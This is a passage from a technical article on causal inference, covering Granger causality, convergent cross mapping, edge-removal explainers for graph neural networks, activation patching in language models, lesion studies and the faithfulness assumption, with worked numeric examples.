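The time-reversal check does not work for the hidden driver h. When time runs backwards, b receives h before a does, so the link from a to b disappears and one from b to a takes its place. The false link therefore passes the check, just as a real one would.

### Systems without randomness

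Granger causality needs each series to have some randomness of its own. Suppose Z copies X exactly, one step late, and Y follows Z with noise:

Z(t) = X(t−1),  Y(t) = Z(t−1) + e(t)

When an analyst includes all three series, neither X nor Z improves the prediction of Y once the other is included, because the past of each already contains the values needed to predict Y. Both links into Y therefore score zero, and Y appears to have no cause. Muhammad and colleagues use this system to show that prediction cannot distinguish the chain X → Z → Y from a direct link X → Y. They exclude such cases by assuming that no variable is an exact function of others.

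Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, defend the score of zero in a similar case. Critics had objected that one variable scored zero even though it appeared in the equation for a second. Barrett and Barnett reply that the second variable's past fully determined the first, so the first had no independent influence to measure. This is correct as a statement about information, but it would mislead someone planning an experiment, because setting Z by hand in the example above would change Y.

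Systems of interacting parts raise a subtler problem. In this model of two populations, x affects y but y does not affect x:

x(t+1) = 3.8·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

y(t+1) = y(t)·(3.5 − 3.5·y(t) − 0.1·x(t))

If x is 0.4 and y is 0.5, the next y is 0.5 × 1.71 = 0.855. We can also work backwards to recover x. Dividing 0.855 by 0.5 gives 1.71, and 3.5 − 1.75 − 1.71 = 0.04, which is 0.1 times x. Two successive values of y therefore determine x exactly, and the two equations then give the next y. Since the past of y is enough to predict y perfectly, the past of x cannot improve the prediction. With a linear regression, which would miss this relation, x might still appear to help. With a sufficiently flexible predictor it would not, so here a better model of the data hides a real cause. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* notes a milder form of this effect, in which Granger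 signals can become very weak when a system has little randomness.

In 2012 the ecologist George Sugihara and colleagues proposed convergent cross mapping for such systems. Unlike Granger causality, which predicts the effect from the cause, it reconstructs the cause from the effect. This is possible because y's history contains a record of x when x drives y. To estimate x at a given moment, the method finds other moments when y had followed nearly the same path over the last few steps, and averages the values x had then. It repeats this for many moments and correlates the estimates with the real values of x. If the correlation rises towards a stable level as more data are used, researchers infer that x drives y.

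Cross mapping can also miss real links and report false ones. If x drives y so strongly that x's state determines y's, then x's history also gives good estimates of y, and the method reports influence in both directions. A shared rhythm, such as the seasons, can make two unconnected series look coupled. Noise can also make the method report the wrong direction. In the white-noise example, y(t) = x(t−1) + e(t), the recent path of x includes x(t−1), so it gives good estimates of y(t), which the method takes as a sign that y drives x. The path of y up to time t contains no information about x(t), so the method finds no support for the true link. Sugihara's group designed cross mapping for largely deterministic systems, and later versions that compare several time shifts can expose this error. Still, a researcher has to know roughly how random the system is before choosing between cross mapping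 and Granger causality, since each can fail where the other works.

### The dispute in neuroscience

Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon brought several of these worries together in their 2017 paper, *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective*. They studied the version of Geweke's measure that breaks F down by frequency, which neuroscientists use to ask, for example, whether one brain area drives another's 10 Hz rhythm. Their simulations supported two criticisms, one about how the measure is estimated and the other about what it means.

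The estimation problem comes from fitting the full and reduced regressions separately. Take the x with 90% memory again, without measurement noise. The full regression needs only one past value of x. But each past value of y is a noisy reading of x, so the best prediction of y from its own past uses all of them. With only one, the reduced regression leaves a variance of 2.68 instead of the correct 2.48, and F is 0.99 instead of 0.91. Adding more past values reduces this bias but makes the result noisier, because each one adds a coefficient to estimate. In the frequency version, the mismatch between the two fits can produce negative scores, which are meaningless.

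Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that a remedy already existed. An analyst can fit only the full model and derive the reduced one from it mathematically. One way is to use a state-space model, which treats the recorded series as readings of unseen variables that change over time. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, then repeated the original simulation, in which node 1 drives node 2 and node 2 drives node 3. Separate fits produced strong bias with three past values and very unstable results with twenty, as Stokes and Purdon had found. The state-space estimates closely followed the true values.

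Stokes and Purdon accepted this in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017). They said they had not known of the earlier state-space papers, and withdrew a claim that a widely used software package had the flaw. They also pointed out that many analysts still fit the two regressions separately, probably without knowing the risk. Both sides therefore agree on the estimation problem, and readers of an older Granger study can check which procedure it used.

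The second criticism concerns the receiver. The simulation had a sender with a 50 Hz rhythm and a receiver whose own rhythm was 10, 30 or 50 Hz. The measure was identical in all three cases. The white-noise example shows why, if y also keeps a fraction c of its own previous value:

y(t) = c·y(t−1) + x(t−1) + e(t)

Both regressions include y(t−1), so both remove the term with c. F is therefore 0.69 whether c is 0 or 0.9, although y has no memory in the first case and in the second drifts slowly with five times the variance. Stokes and Purdon considered this a serious defect. Neuroscientists usually want to explain an observed effect, such as a slow rhythm in y, and the measure leaves out the part of the mechanism that makes y slow.

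No one disputed the mathematics, and Faes and colleagues found the property entirely reasonable because a related measure gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the sender. Multiplying that share by the receiver's total power recovers the rhythm and splits it into a part that comes from the sender and a part that does not. This resolves the practical complaint for two series, as long as researchers report the receiver's spectrum along with the causal measure.

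Barnett and colleagues answered that Granger causality is meant to measure directed functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between signals over time, rather than effective connectivity, the circuit that produces the signals. For Gaussian series, F is equivalent to transfer entropy, a measure of how much the past of one series reduces uncertainty about the next value of another. In the white-noise example, x supplies half a bit per step. On this view, leaving out the receiver's own dynamics is not a fault, because F isn't meant to describe the circuit.

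In their reply, Stokes and Purdon granted that information flow and mechanism are different in principle. They doubted that researchers distinguish them in practice, since people who want to explain a brain will read "directed information flow" as a statement about its wiring. They added that the score depends on the chosen model, which many papers do not report.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018) ended the exchange with *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*. They compared the regression model to the straight line behind a correlation coefficient, which nobody takes for a physical mechanism. They also argued that Granger causality can search a recording without hypotheses prepared in advance, because it assumes little beyond a system that a linear model with noise describes reasonably well. Dynamic causal modelling, which does aim to describe circuits, can only compare a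 small set of such hypotheses.

### What "causal" promises

If "causal" means only better prediction, Barnett and colleagues are right, and the method does what it claims when the recording is adequate. The failures in this section then come from inadequate recordings. If "causal" means that stimulating x would have an effect, a positive F is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The slowly sampled link scored zero although stimulation would have an effect, and the hidden driver produced a positive score where stimulation would have none.

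The size of F is a poor guide to the effect of stimulation even when the link is real. In the white-noise example, raising x by 1 always raises the next y by 1. If the variance of y's own noise falls from 1 to 0.25, F rises from 0.69 to 1.61, although the effect of raising x has not changed. Barrett and Barnett had presented this as an advantage four years before the dispute. Changing the units of x alters the regression coefficients but not F, and they argue that a measure of effect should behave this way. They use "effect" to mean the reduction in prediction error, whereas an experimenter would mean the change in y produced by stimulating x.

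Chicharro and Ledberg (2012) raise a difficulty for both sides in *When Two Become One*. They show that how a system's connections contribute to its natural activity, without any outside disturbance, often cannot be described as the effect of one part on another. In such systems, even someone who knew the whole circuit could not give a single number for how much x drives y during natural activity.

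In simulated brains, researchers can compare Granger scores with known connections. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, published in January 2026, did this using models of interacting brain regions with both excitatory and inhibitory links. The relation between the scores and connection strengths was "frequently broken", and non-linear behaviour altered it further. *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks* (2008) was more favourable. In its simulations, the scores rose with synaptic strength along an S-shaped curve, so they were least reliable for very weak and very strong connections. It also tracked changes in a living network of cortical neurons and concluded that Granger causality may be more sensitive than an analysis of firing rates. However, comparing two statistical methods does not show that the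 inferred links were real.

Bloniasz (2022) reviewed the dispute in *Big Data, Granger Causality Analysis, and the Undecidability Property of Neuroimaging* and argued that researchers can use Granger causality to generate hypotheses about which brain areas interact, but need other evidence before using it to reinterpret a biological account that nobody has corroborated.

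## Removing one part at a time: Granger-style explainers, ablations and lesions

Granger causality compares a prediction made with a certain piece of information to one made without it. Researchers who study a trained neural network can make the same comparison by experiment, because they can remove a part and run the network again. Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, built a method called Gem on this idea. A graph neural network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. In each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbours and updates its own state. Gem explains a prediction by picking out a small set of edges. It scores each edge by how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, rises when that edge is missing:

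score(e) = loss(graph without e) − loss(whole graph)

This formula doesn't include time, which isn't needed to tell cause from effect here because the edge is an input, the prediction is an output, and deleting the edge is an intervention. Gem still assumes, as Granger's method does, that removing a part by itself shows how important it is.

### Two parts that can replace each other

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when its mechanism is intact and 0.1 when the mechanism is broken. Breaking the mechanism then raises the usual loss, −ln p, by about 2.20, from 0.105 to 2.303. The mechanism depends on two edges. In an OR mechanism either edge is enough, in an AND mechanism the network needs both, and in an additive mechanism each edge contributes half.

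| Mechanism | Rise in loss without edge 1 | Without edge 2 | Without both | Shapley value of each edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| AND | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Additive | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Removing one edge at a time gives both edges of the OR mechanism a score of zero, although the prediction depends entirely on them. It gives each edge of the AND mechanism a score equal to the mechanism's full effect, so the two scores add up to twice that effect.

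Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts. They can be calculated by adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the improvement each part brings. In the OR mechanism, the first edge added brings the whole improvement of 2.20 and the second brings nothing. In the AND mechanism, the second edge brings all of it. Each edge comes first in half of the orders, so its value is 1.10 in both mechanisms. Shapley values therefore avoid the zero scores and divide the credit fairly, but they cannot distinguish the three mechanisms.

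Removing both edges together distinguishes OR, AND and additive mechanisms, if we compare the result with the single removals. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects for OR, smaller for AND and equal for the additive mechanism. But there can be too many combinations to test easily. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing only pairs would miss cases where any one of three heads is enough to produce the behavior.

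Single removals are enough in some systems. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that removing any number of edges from one layer of a linear graph network changes the output by exactly the sum of their separate effects. This result does not cover Gem, which removes an edge from every layer at once. Even in a linear network, one path can then use the same edge at several steps, so effects can multiply instead of adding.

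Gem's full procedure is also better at detecting OR mechanisms than its formula suggests. After scoring the edges, it goes through them from least to most important and permanently deletes each one unless doing so raises the loss. In the OR example, deleting the first edge does not raise the loss, but deleting the second would then break the mechanism, so Gem keeps it. The explanation contains one of the two edges, and which one depends on the search order. However, Gem discards the lowest-scoring edges before this pass, and if both redundant edges were among them, the explanation would contain neither.

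The usual test of such explanations, also used for Gem, is to feed each one back into the network and count how often the network makes the same prediction as it does for the whole graph. One edge of an OR pair passes this test, so the test would not reveal that the other edge is missing. On a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, Gem's explanations passed 66% of the time with 15 edges and 83% with 30. GNNExplainer, an earlier method that adjusts a weight on every edge, scored 67% and 81%. Gem's clearer advantage was speed. On one synthetic dataset, it took 0.5 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 265 for GNNExplainer.

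### What it means to remove an edge

Removing a single edge can mean deleting it or setting its message to zero, and the two can give different results. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, and each message has the value 6. If we delete one edge from the graph, the node averages the two remaining messages and still gets 6, so the neighbours look interchangeable, as in an OR mechanism. If we keep the edge but set its message to zero, the average falls to 4, and the neighbours look additive.

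Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, tested how much the kind of removal matters. They ranked edges using each kind, then scored every ranking under both kinds by how much removing its top edges changed the output. In networks that sum their messages, the two kinds should be equivalent, and the results agreed to within 0.00001. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network type where the choice could matter, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal used to build it. A high score may therefore just mean that the explainer and its evaluator used the same kind of removal. Di Mauro and colleagues do not call either kind correct, because one concerns the graph and the other a message within it.

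Removal also cannot test a part that is absent. If a network classifies a molecule as harmless because it lacks a certain bond, deleting other bonds will not reveal this. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) compares several methods that look for a change to the graph that would alter the prediction. On two datasets, its XPlore method found such a change in every case, while the deletion-based CF-GNNExplainer did so in about half. On one of them, XPlore made much larger changes to the graph, which makes its explanations harder to use. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which covers methods that can both add and remove edges, calls for more standardised benchmarks.

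### What Gem's critics assume instead

The three researchers behind Gem soon criticised it in *OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022), which they wrote with Hao Wang. They objected that Gem's procedure implies that edges contribute independently, although the parts of a graph depend on one another. The Gem paper had acknowledged this problem and tried to reduce it with extra rules, such as requiring the chosen edges to be connected.

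OrphicX looks for causes in a compressed description of the graph. It assumes that this description divides into causal factors, Z, and spurious ones, and that the node attributes, X, are a confounder because they affect both the graph's structure and the prediction. To remove their influence, it averages over the attributes:

P(y | do(Z)) = Σ P(y | Z, X) · P(X), summed over the values of X

This replaces an assumption about edges with one about the causal graph. If the attributes are not the only confounder, the formula gives the wrong estimate of the effect. The method does not clearly solve the OR problem either. Its training objective penalises large explanations and rewards those that preserve the prediction, and both terms favour keeping one redundant edge over keeping two.

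Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, go further and argue that Gem and OrphicX are inspired by causality but do not give causal explanations. They note that Granger causality shows only that one variable helps predict another, not which is the cause. This objection is fair for Granger causality in recordings but weaker against Gem, because Gem deletes the edge.

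CXGNN assumes a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and some noise. It builds one model around each node in the graph, using only neighbours within a fixed number of steps, and returns the neighbourhood whose model scores best. It therefore cannot find a mechanism that involves two groups of atoms too far apart to fit in one neighbourhood.

In one test, Behnam and Wang attached a house-shaped group of five nodes to random graphs. CXGNN returned exactly that group every time, OrphicX did so 39% of the time and Gem 0.8%. Gem found 98% of the group's nodes but added others. The comparison seems to favour CXGNN, because the paper describes training it on node labels, which in these graphs mark the group's nodes. On real molecules, CXGNN's reported match rates were 67% and 75% under a looser criterion, which also counts an answer as a match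 if it is only part of the correct group but has at least 60% of its nodes.

Later comparisons do not show Gem clearly outperforming methods that make no causal claims. In the 2026 paper *CastX*, Yu, Chen and colleagues measured how often the network's prediction stayed the same when they kept only part of each explanation. Gem scored 0.87 on molecules, 0.40 on Reddit discussions and 0.73 on descriptions of images. PGExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges and which the paper classes as associational, scored 0.90, 0.41 and 0.76. He, Rafiey and colleagues also describe the existing comparisons as mixed, with simple gradients often beating more sophisticated methods.

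CastX addresses a different weakness in Gem, its reliance on a single graph. In one molecule, removing a carbon–carbon bond had an effect of 0.35, but the average over similar molecules was 0.03. CastX therefore averages each edge's effect over random variants of the graph. This may also partly expose OR mechanisms, since some variants will lack one of the two edges. If each edge is present 90% of the time, a redundant edge will show about a tenth of its full effect. Averaging improved CastX's scores on the three datasets modestly, from 0.93, 0.52 and 0.90 to 0.95, 0.55 and 0.92.

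### Ablation and patching in language models

Researchers run the same kind of experiment on the internal components of language models. In an ablation, they remove or silence a component, often by setting its activations to zero. In activation patching, they replace its activations with those from another input, as in the interchange interventions described earlier. For example, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activations taken from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then outputs "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling the location.

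Patching can be done by noising, which inserts an activation from a corrupted input into a run that gives the right answer, or by denoising, which inserts an activation from the good run into the corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that this choice determines which mechanisms a researcher can find. Noising either part of an AND mechanism breaks it, but noising one part of an OR mechanism changes nothing because the other part still works. Denoising one part restores the answer in an OR mechanism but not in an AND mechanism, which needs both parts.

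Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore combined noising and denoising in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. They tested this on the 2019 model GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task described earlier. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from parts that earlier work had assigned the same function, which suggests that they are alternatives.

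The combined method also gave more stable results when the researchers changed the random seed of a common search procedure. Among circuits of 5,000 connections, two found by noising alone differed in 127 more connections, on average, than two found by the combined method. Removing the combined method's circuits from the model hurt its performance on the task more, as one would expect if they contained more of the alternatives. But these circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than those found by noising, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show their method is superior. It also means that the most common test of a circuit, whether it works on its own, cannot detect missing alternatives.

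*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same combination of noising and denoising, but this combination can miss some mechanisms. Suppose a model answers correctly if parts A and B both work, or if C and D both work. Noising A leaves the route through C and D intact, and denoising A does nothing without B. By symmetry, all four parts score zero on both tests. A search that deletes parts one after another would find one route, but finding both requires changing parts together.

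### Backup components

Both parts of an OR mechanism are always active, but some components become active only after damage. Suppose one attention head adds 2.0 to the model's score for the correct answer, and a later head normally adds nothing but adds 1.8 if the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 0.2, so that head looks unimportant even though it normally adds 2.0. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found this kind of false negative in large language models.

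The score of 0.2 correctly predicts what happens if an engineer removes the first head, but it understates what the head contributes in the undamaged model. Researchers with full access can measure that contribution by ablating the head while holding all later components at their usual activations, and the score then falls by the full 2.0. This is harder in a brain, where no one can hold all the other neurons at their usual activity.

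Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that such failures follow from defining a cause by what would happen without it. This definition misses causes when any one of several would be sufficient. It also means that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. If the backup head in the example compensated fully, silencing the first head would change the backup, and the backup would change the output, yet the output would stay the same as before the silencing. Mueller still considers interventions more faithful than correlations, and argues that the errors of interventions are at least predictable.

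### Patching a direction instead of a component

Patching can also make a false discovery. Makelov and colleagues studied what happens when researchers patch a single direction in a layer's activations, as they do with the alignment maps described earlier. A small network from their paper shows the problem. It copies its input, x, through three hidden units:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x, output = 2·H2 + H3

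H1 has no effect on the output, and H2 could affect it but is zero for every input, so the network works entirely through H3. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the sum of H1 and H2 from a run on x = 5. The sum must rise from 1 to 5, and the patch divides this increase equally, so H1 becomes 3 and H2 becomes 2. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. The patch produced this output by activating H2, which the network never uses, even though the result seems to show where the network stores x.

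In GPT-2 small, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names in indirect object identification, but it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. They do not reject the method as a whole, because they also found a direction in the running total of activations passed from layer to layer, and that direction passed further checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by discarding the part of it that the next layer cannot detect and patching along the rest. If the effect mostly disappeared, they counted the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this test to H3, the unit that carries the signal. The patch raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test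 wrongly classed H3 as illusory.

This result depends on whether we rescale the remaining part to unit length. If we do, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, the patch along H3 gives the full 5. But so does the patch along the false direction, which combines H1 and H2, so both pass the test. Without rescaling, H3 keeps 20% of its effect and the false direction keeps 40%. The reply therefore exposes a weakness in the test, at least for this network. H2 is still not part of the normal mechanism, since it is zero for every input.

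Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers concerned, patching produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model was right 91.6% of the time. They took this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the model's preference between the two names, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. The apparent carry direction in Llama 3.1 8B, described earlier, is stronger evidence for the original concern, because the model barely needed it for addition.

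### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this reasoning on a system that engineers fully understand. As *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) recounts, they simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in home computers and game consoles in the 1970s and 1980s. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours" and applied standard neuroscience methods, including removing transistors one at a time. The results resembled those from real brains, but none of the methods revealed how the processor works.

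Some lesions stopped one game but left another running. In a brain, this might look like the discovery of a "Donkey Kong neuron". *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that this inference fails because the transistors carry out general operations, such as decoding instructions, that one game happens to use and another does not. This error differs from the one in the OR example. The lesion correctly shows that the game needs the transistor, and the mistake is to assume that a part needed for only one of the tested behaviours exists for that behaviour.

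Researchers often address the limits of single lesions with multi-lesion analysis. They silence parts in many combinations, measure performance each time and calculate each part's contribution, often as a Shapley value. This can reveal redundant parts that single lesions miss. Researchers also need to report the joint effects, because two parts can have the same Shapley values whether either part is enough or both are needed. A brain divided into 20 regions has 190 pairs of regions but more than a million possible combinations. The processor has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, so even testing every pair would be a large project.

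More lesions would not correct the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor, however, because that game would still need it and the other games would still run without it. Testing more programs could correct it, because another program that uses the same operation would also fail without the transistor. To choose those programs, researchers need some idea of what the operation might be. *The Giant Hippocampus* therefore argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs.

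## Faithfulness: reading no correlation as no cause

Silencing one part of a system can have no visible effect because another part takes over. Similarly, in passive data, a cause can show no correlation with its effect if something else offsets it. Most causal discovery methods rule this out by assuming faithfulness.

### The converse of the Markov condition

The exact definition uses a property of graphs called d-separation. A set of variables S blocks a path between X and Y in either of two cases:

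- The path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S.
- The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its effects is in S.

S d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. The two conditions can then be written as converses:

Markov condition: if S d-separates X and Y, then X and Y are independent given S.

Faithfulness: if X and Y are independent given S, then S d-separates X and Y.

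Roughly, the Markov condition rules out correlation without a causal connection, and faithfulness rules out a causal connection without correlation. The Markov condition eliminates few graphs by itself. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* that a graph linking every pair of variables satisfies the condition whatever the data, because such a graph implies no independences. Faithfulness rules out that graph if the data contain any independence.

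### Two effects that cancel

Suppose X raises Y by 2 directly. X also raises Z by 1, and Z lowers Y by 2:

Z = X + e₁

Y = 2X − 2Z + e₂

Here X and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = e₂ − 2e₁. The X terms cancel, so X and Y are independent even though X affects Y by two routes.

The PC algorithm, one of the best-known methods of causal discovery, would analyse an unlimited amount of this data as follows:

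1. It starts by linking every pair: X–Y, X–Z and Z–Y.
2. It removes the link between any two variables that are uncorrelated. The X–Y correlation is 0, so that link goes. The other two correlations are 0.71 for X–Z and −0.63 for Z–Y, so those links stay.
3. It tests the remaining links again with the third variable held constant. The correlations are now 0.91 and −0.89, so both links stay.
4. It looks for colliders. X and Y both have a link to Z but none to each other, and they were independent before Z was held constant. In a chain or fork through Z, they would be independent only once Z was known. The algorithm therefore reports X → Z ← Y.

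The true arrows are X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y. The algorithm has left out X → Y and reversed Z → Y. More data would not help, because the false graph reproduces exactly the same joint distribution with the equation Z = X − 0.4Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.2.

An experiment that changed only X would seem to confirm the false graph, because the average of Y would stay the same. Raising Z would expose the error, because Y would fall. Knowing the order of events would also expose it. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) note in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that an analyst who knows the order can test each arrow directly, which avoids problems with faithfulness. If X comes first and Y last, regressing Y on X and Z gives the correct effects, 2 and −2.

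A dispute in criminology had the same form. *Functional Robustness* (Boone, 2019) describes a large experiment that gave money to some released prisoners and found that they reoffended about as often as those who got none. Rossi and colleagues analysed the experiment and proposed that the payments reduced crime directly but also increased unemployment, which raised crime by the same amount. Critics preferred the simpler conclusion that the payments had no influence, which is also the conclusion that follows from assuming faithfulness. The choice matters for policy because, if Rossi and colleagues were right, payments that did not discourage work would have reduced crime.

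### Is exact cancellation improbable?

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines gave the standard defence of faithfulness. If the direct effect of X on Y is a, the effect of X on Z is b, and the effect of Z on Y is c, the two routes from X to Y cancel only when a = −bc. The values that satisfy this equation form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values. Because the surface has no volume, exact cancellation has zero probability if a, b and c are drawn from a smooth probability distribution over that space.

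The geometry is correct, but the conclusion also requires that the values arise independently of their combined effect. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen, 2013) compares the argument to one about fractions. A number drawn at random from the number line has zero probability of being a fraction, yet people often encounter fractions because they do not choose numbers at random. Evolution does not produce values at random either. Organisms whose internal processes balanced were more likely to survive, so balanced values should be common in biology.

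Andersen's example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together keep the cells' salt content steady. Andersen argues that external and internal salinity are therefore independent throughout the range the slugs normally encounter, although one affects the other in several ways. Biologists who know that salt matters to slugs would take this independence as a reason to look for a mechanism, but an algorithm that has only the measurements would delete the link. But a passage Andersen quotes from the original research reports that sodium and potassium in the cells fall in low salinity and rise in high salinity, so the balance is probably only approximate.

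The philosopher Daniel Steel had already answered a similar objection about policymakers. Suppose a city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths from rising. Road quality then has no net effect on deaths. Steel argued that such a case is likely only if something pushes the effects towards cancellation, as the city's hiring does, and nothing else makes them vary much, a condition he called homogeneity. He thought homogeneity usually fails in biology and social science, where the strength of each effect depends on many varying factors. Even when it fails, an analyst who pools data from many cities can still miss the link between roads and deaths, because positive net effects in some cities and negative ones in others can average close to zero.

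### Neurons that compensate

Steel's argument also requires that each effect can still vary continuously once the others are known. Boone argues that this condition does not hold in neurons, which constantly replace their proteins but must keep working for decades.

Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, fire in short bursts. A small net inward current after the first spike drives the burst, and this current is the difference between much larger inward and outward currents. In 2005, Swensen and Bean used a drug to block part of the inward sodium current. With a quarter of it blocked, every cell kept bursting. With half blocked, 70% did, and with three-quarters blocked, none did. Blocking sodium changed the shape of the spike, which reduced the outward potassium currents by about half.

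Sodium therefore raises the net current directly and lowers it by increasing the potassium current. This is the triangle from the example, with sodium as X, potassium as Z and the net current as Y. The same spike governs both routes, so the effects are coupled. In Boone's simplified model, any two of them determine the third, and the system stays on the surface where a = −bc, so the zero-volume argument does not apply.

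The coupling is imperfect, since 30% of the cells stopped bursting when half the sodium current was gone. An experiment comparing these cells with untreated ones would probably detect the difference. Boone expects natural variation in a healthy cell to stay within the range where bursting persists, so the link would be much harder to find from that variation. Swensen and Bean could look for the compensating mechanism because they already knew that sodium mattered.

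### Near-cancellation in finite samples

Even if exact cancellation never happened, a method with a limited sample could not distinguish a very weak correlation from zero. If the direct effect in the example is 2.05 instead of 2, the correlation between X and Y is 0.022, and a standard test needs about 16,000 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,000 observations, PC would usually draw the same false graph as before. More data would eventually correct this error, so it is not strictly a blind spot, but few studies have that much data.

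Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, defined a stricter version of faithfulness. A system is λ-strong-faithful if every correlation, including those measured with other variables held constant, is larger than λ in size unless the graph forces it to be zero. They note that choosing a small enough λ can make the probability of violating this assumption as small as one likes. How small λ has to be matters in practice because the random error in a measured correlation is about one divided by the square root of the sample size.

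Uhler and colleagues measured this by simulating 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with effect sizes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The table shows their results for ten variables with an average of two links each. The sample sizes come from the square-root rule.

| λ | Sample size with a random error of about λ | Share of systems that violate λ-strong-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | nearly 100% |
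| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 70% |

These figures are the shares of systems with at least one correlation that is too small, not the shares of arrows that PC gets wrong. PC does not need all of these correlations, but the shares fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only those between directly linked variables, with limited sets of other variables held constant.

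Some violations come from weak effects and others from cancellation, so the researchers repeated the simulation without any weak effects to separate the two. This reduced violations in graphs with few links but made little difference in dense ones, where many routes connect the same variables and can offset each other. By their formulas, with ten variables and λ = 0.01, violations make up at least 9% of the possible effect sizes in a branching tree, where only one route joins any two variables. They make up at least 37% if the links form a single ring, and more than 99.9% if eight parallel routes lead from one variable to another.

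These figures depend on the uniform distribution of effect sizes. Uhler and colleagues point out that a distribution with more small effects would give more violations and one with more large effects would give fewer. The problem is also specific to methods that test correlations one at a time. Methods that score whole graphs can replace strong faithfulness with a different assumption about effect sizes, but nobody had worked out in general which assumption is easier to satisfy.

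### Thermostats

A thermostat makes correlations disappear without any special choice of effect sizes. Outdoor temperature and heating both affect indoor temperature. When the weather turns cold, the thermostat turns up the heating, so the indoor temperature hardly changes. Over a winter, indoor temperature correlates with neither of its causes, while heating correlates strongly with outdoor temperature.

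Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller of this type. In terms of a thermostat, the correlations were:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and indoor temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Outside and indoor temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Outside temperature and heating | No, only through indoor temperature | −0.999 |

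Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero in this simulation. PC would therefore output a graph in which the heating and the weather are directly linked and indoor temperature is connected to neither.

Moderate changes to the controller's settings do not restore the missing correlations, because any working thermostat has to remove most of them. Allowing loops in the graph isn't enough either, since methods that allow them usually still assume some form of faithfulness. Changing the target temperature does help. When Kennaway let it vary at random, heating and indoor temperature correlated at 0.72. A researcher could do the same in a house by turning the dial, but in a living organism the target may be hard to find, let alone change.

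### The Watt governor

Weinberger argues that philosophers have usually described such systems with the wrong diagram, a triangle in which causal routes cancel out. His main example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows. If the engine slows, the arms drop and open the valve, letting in more steam.

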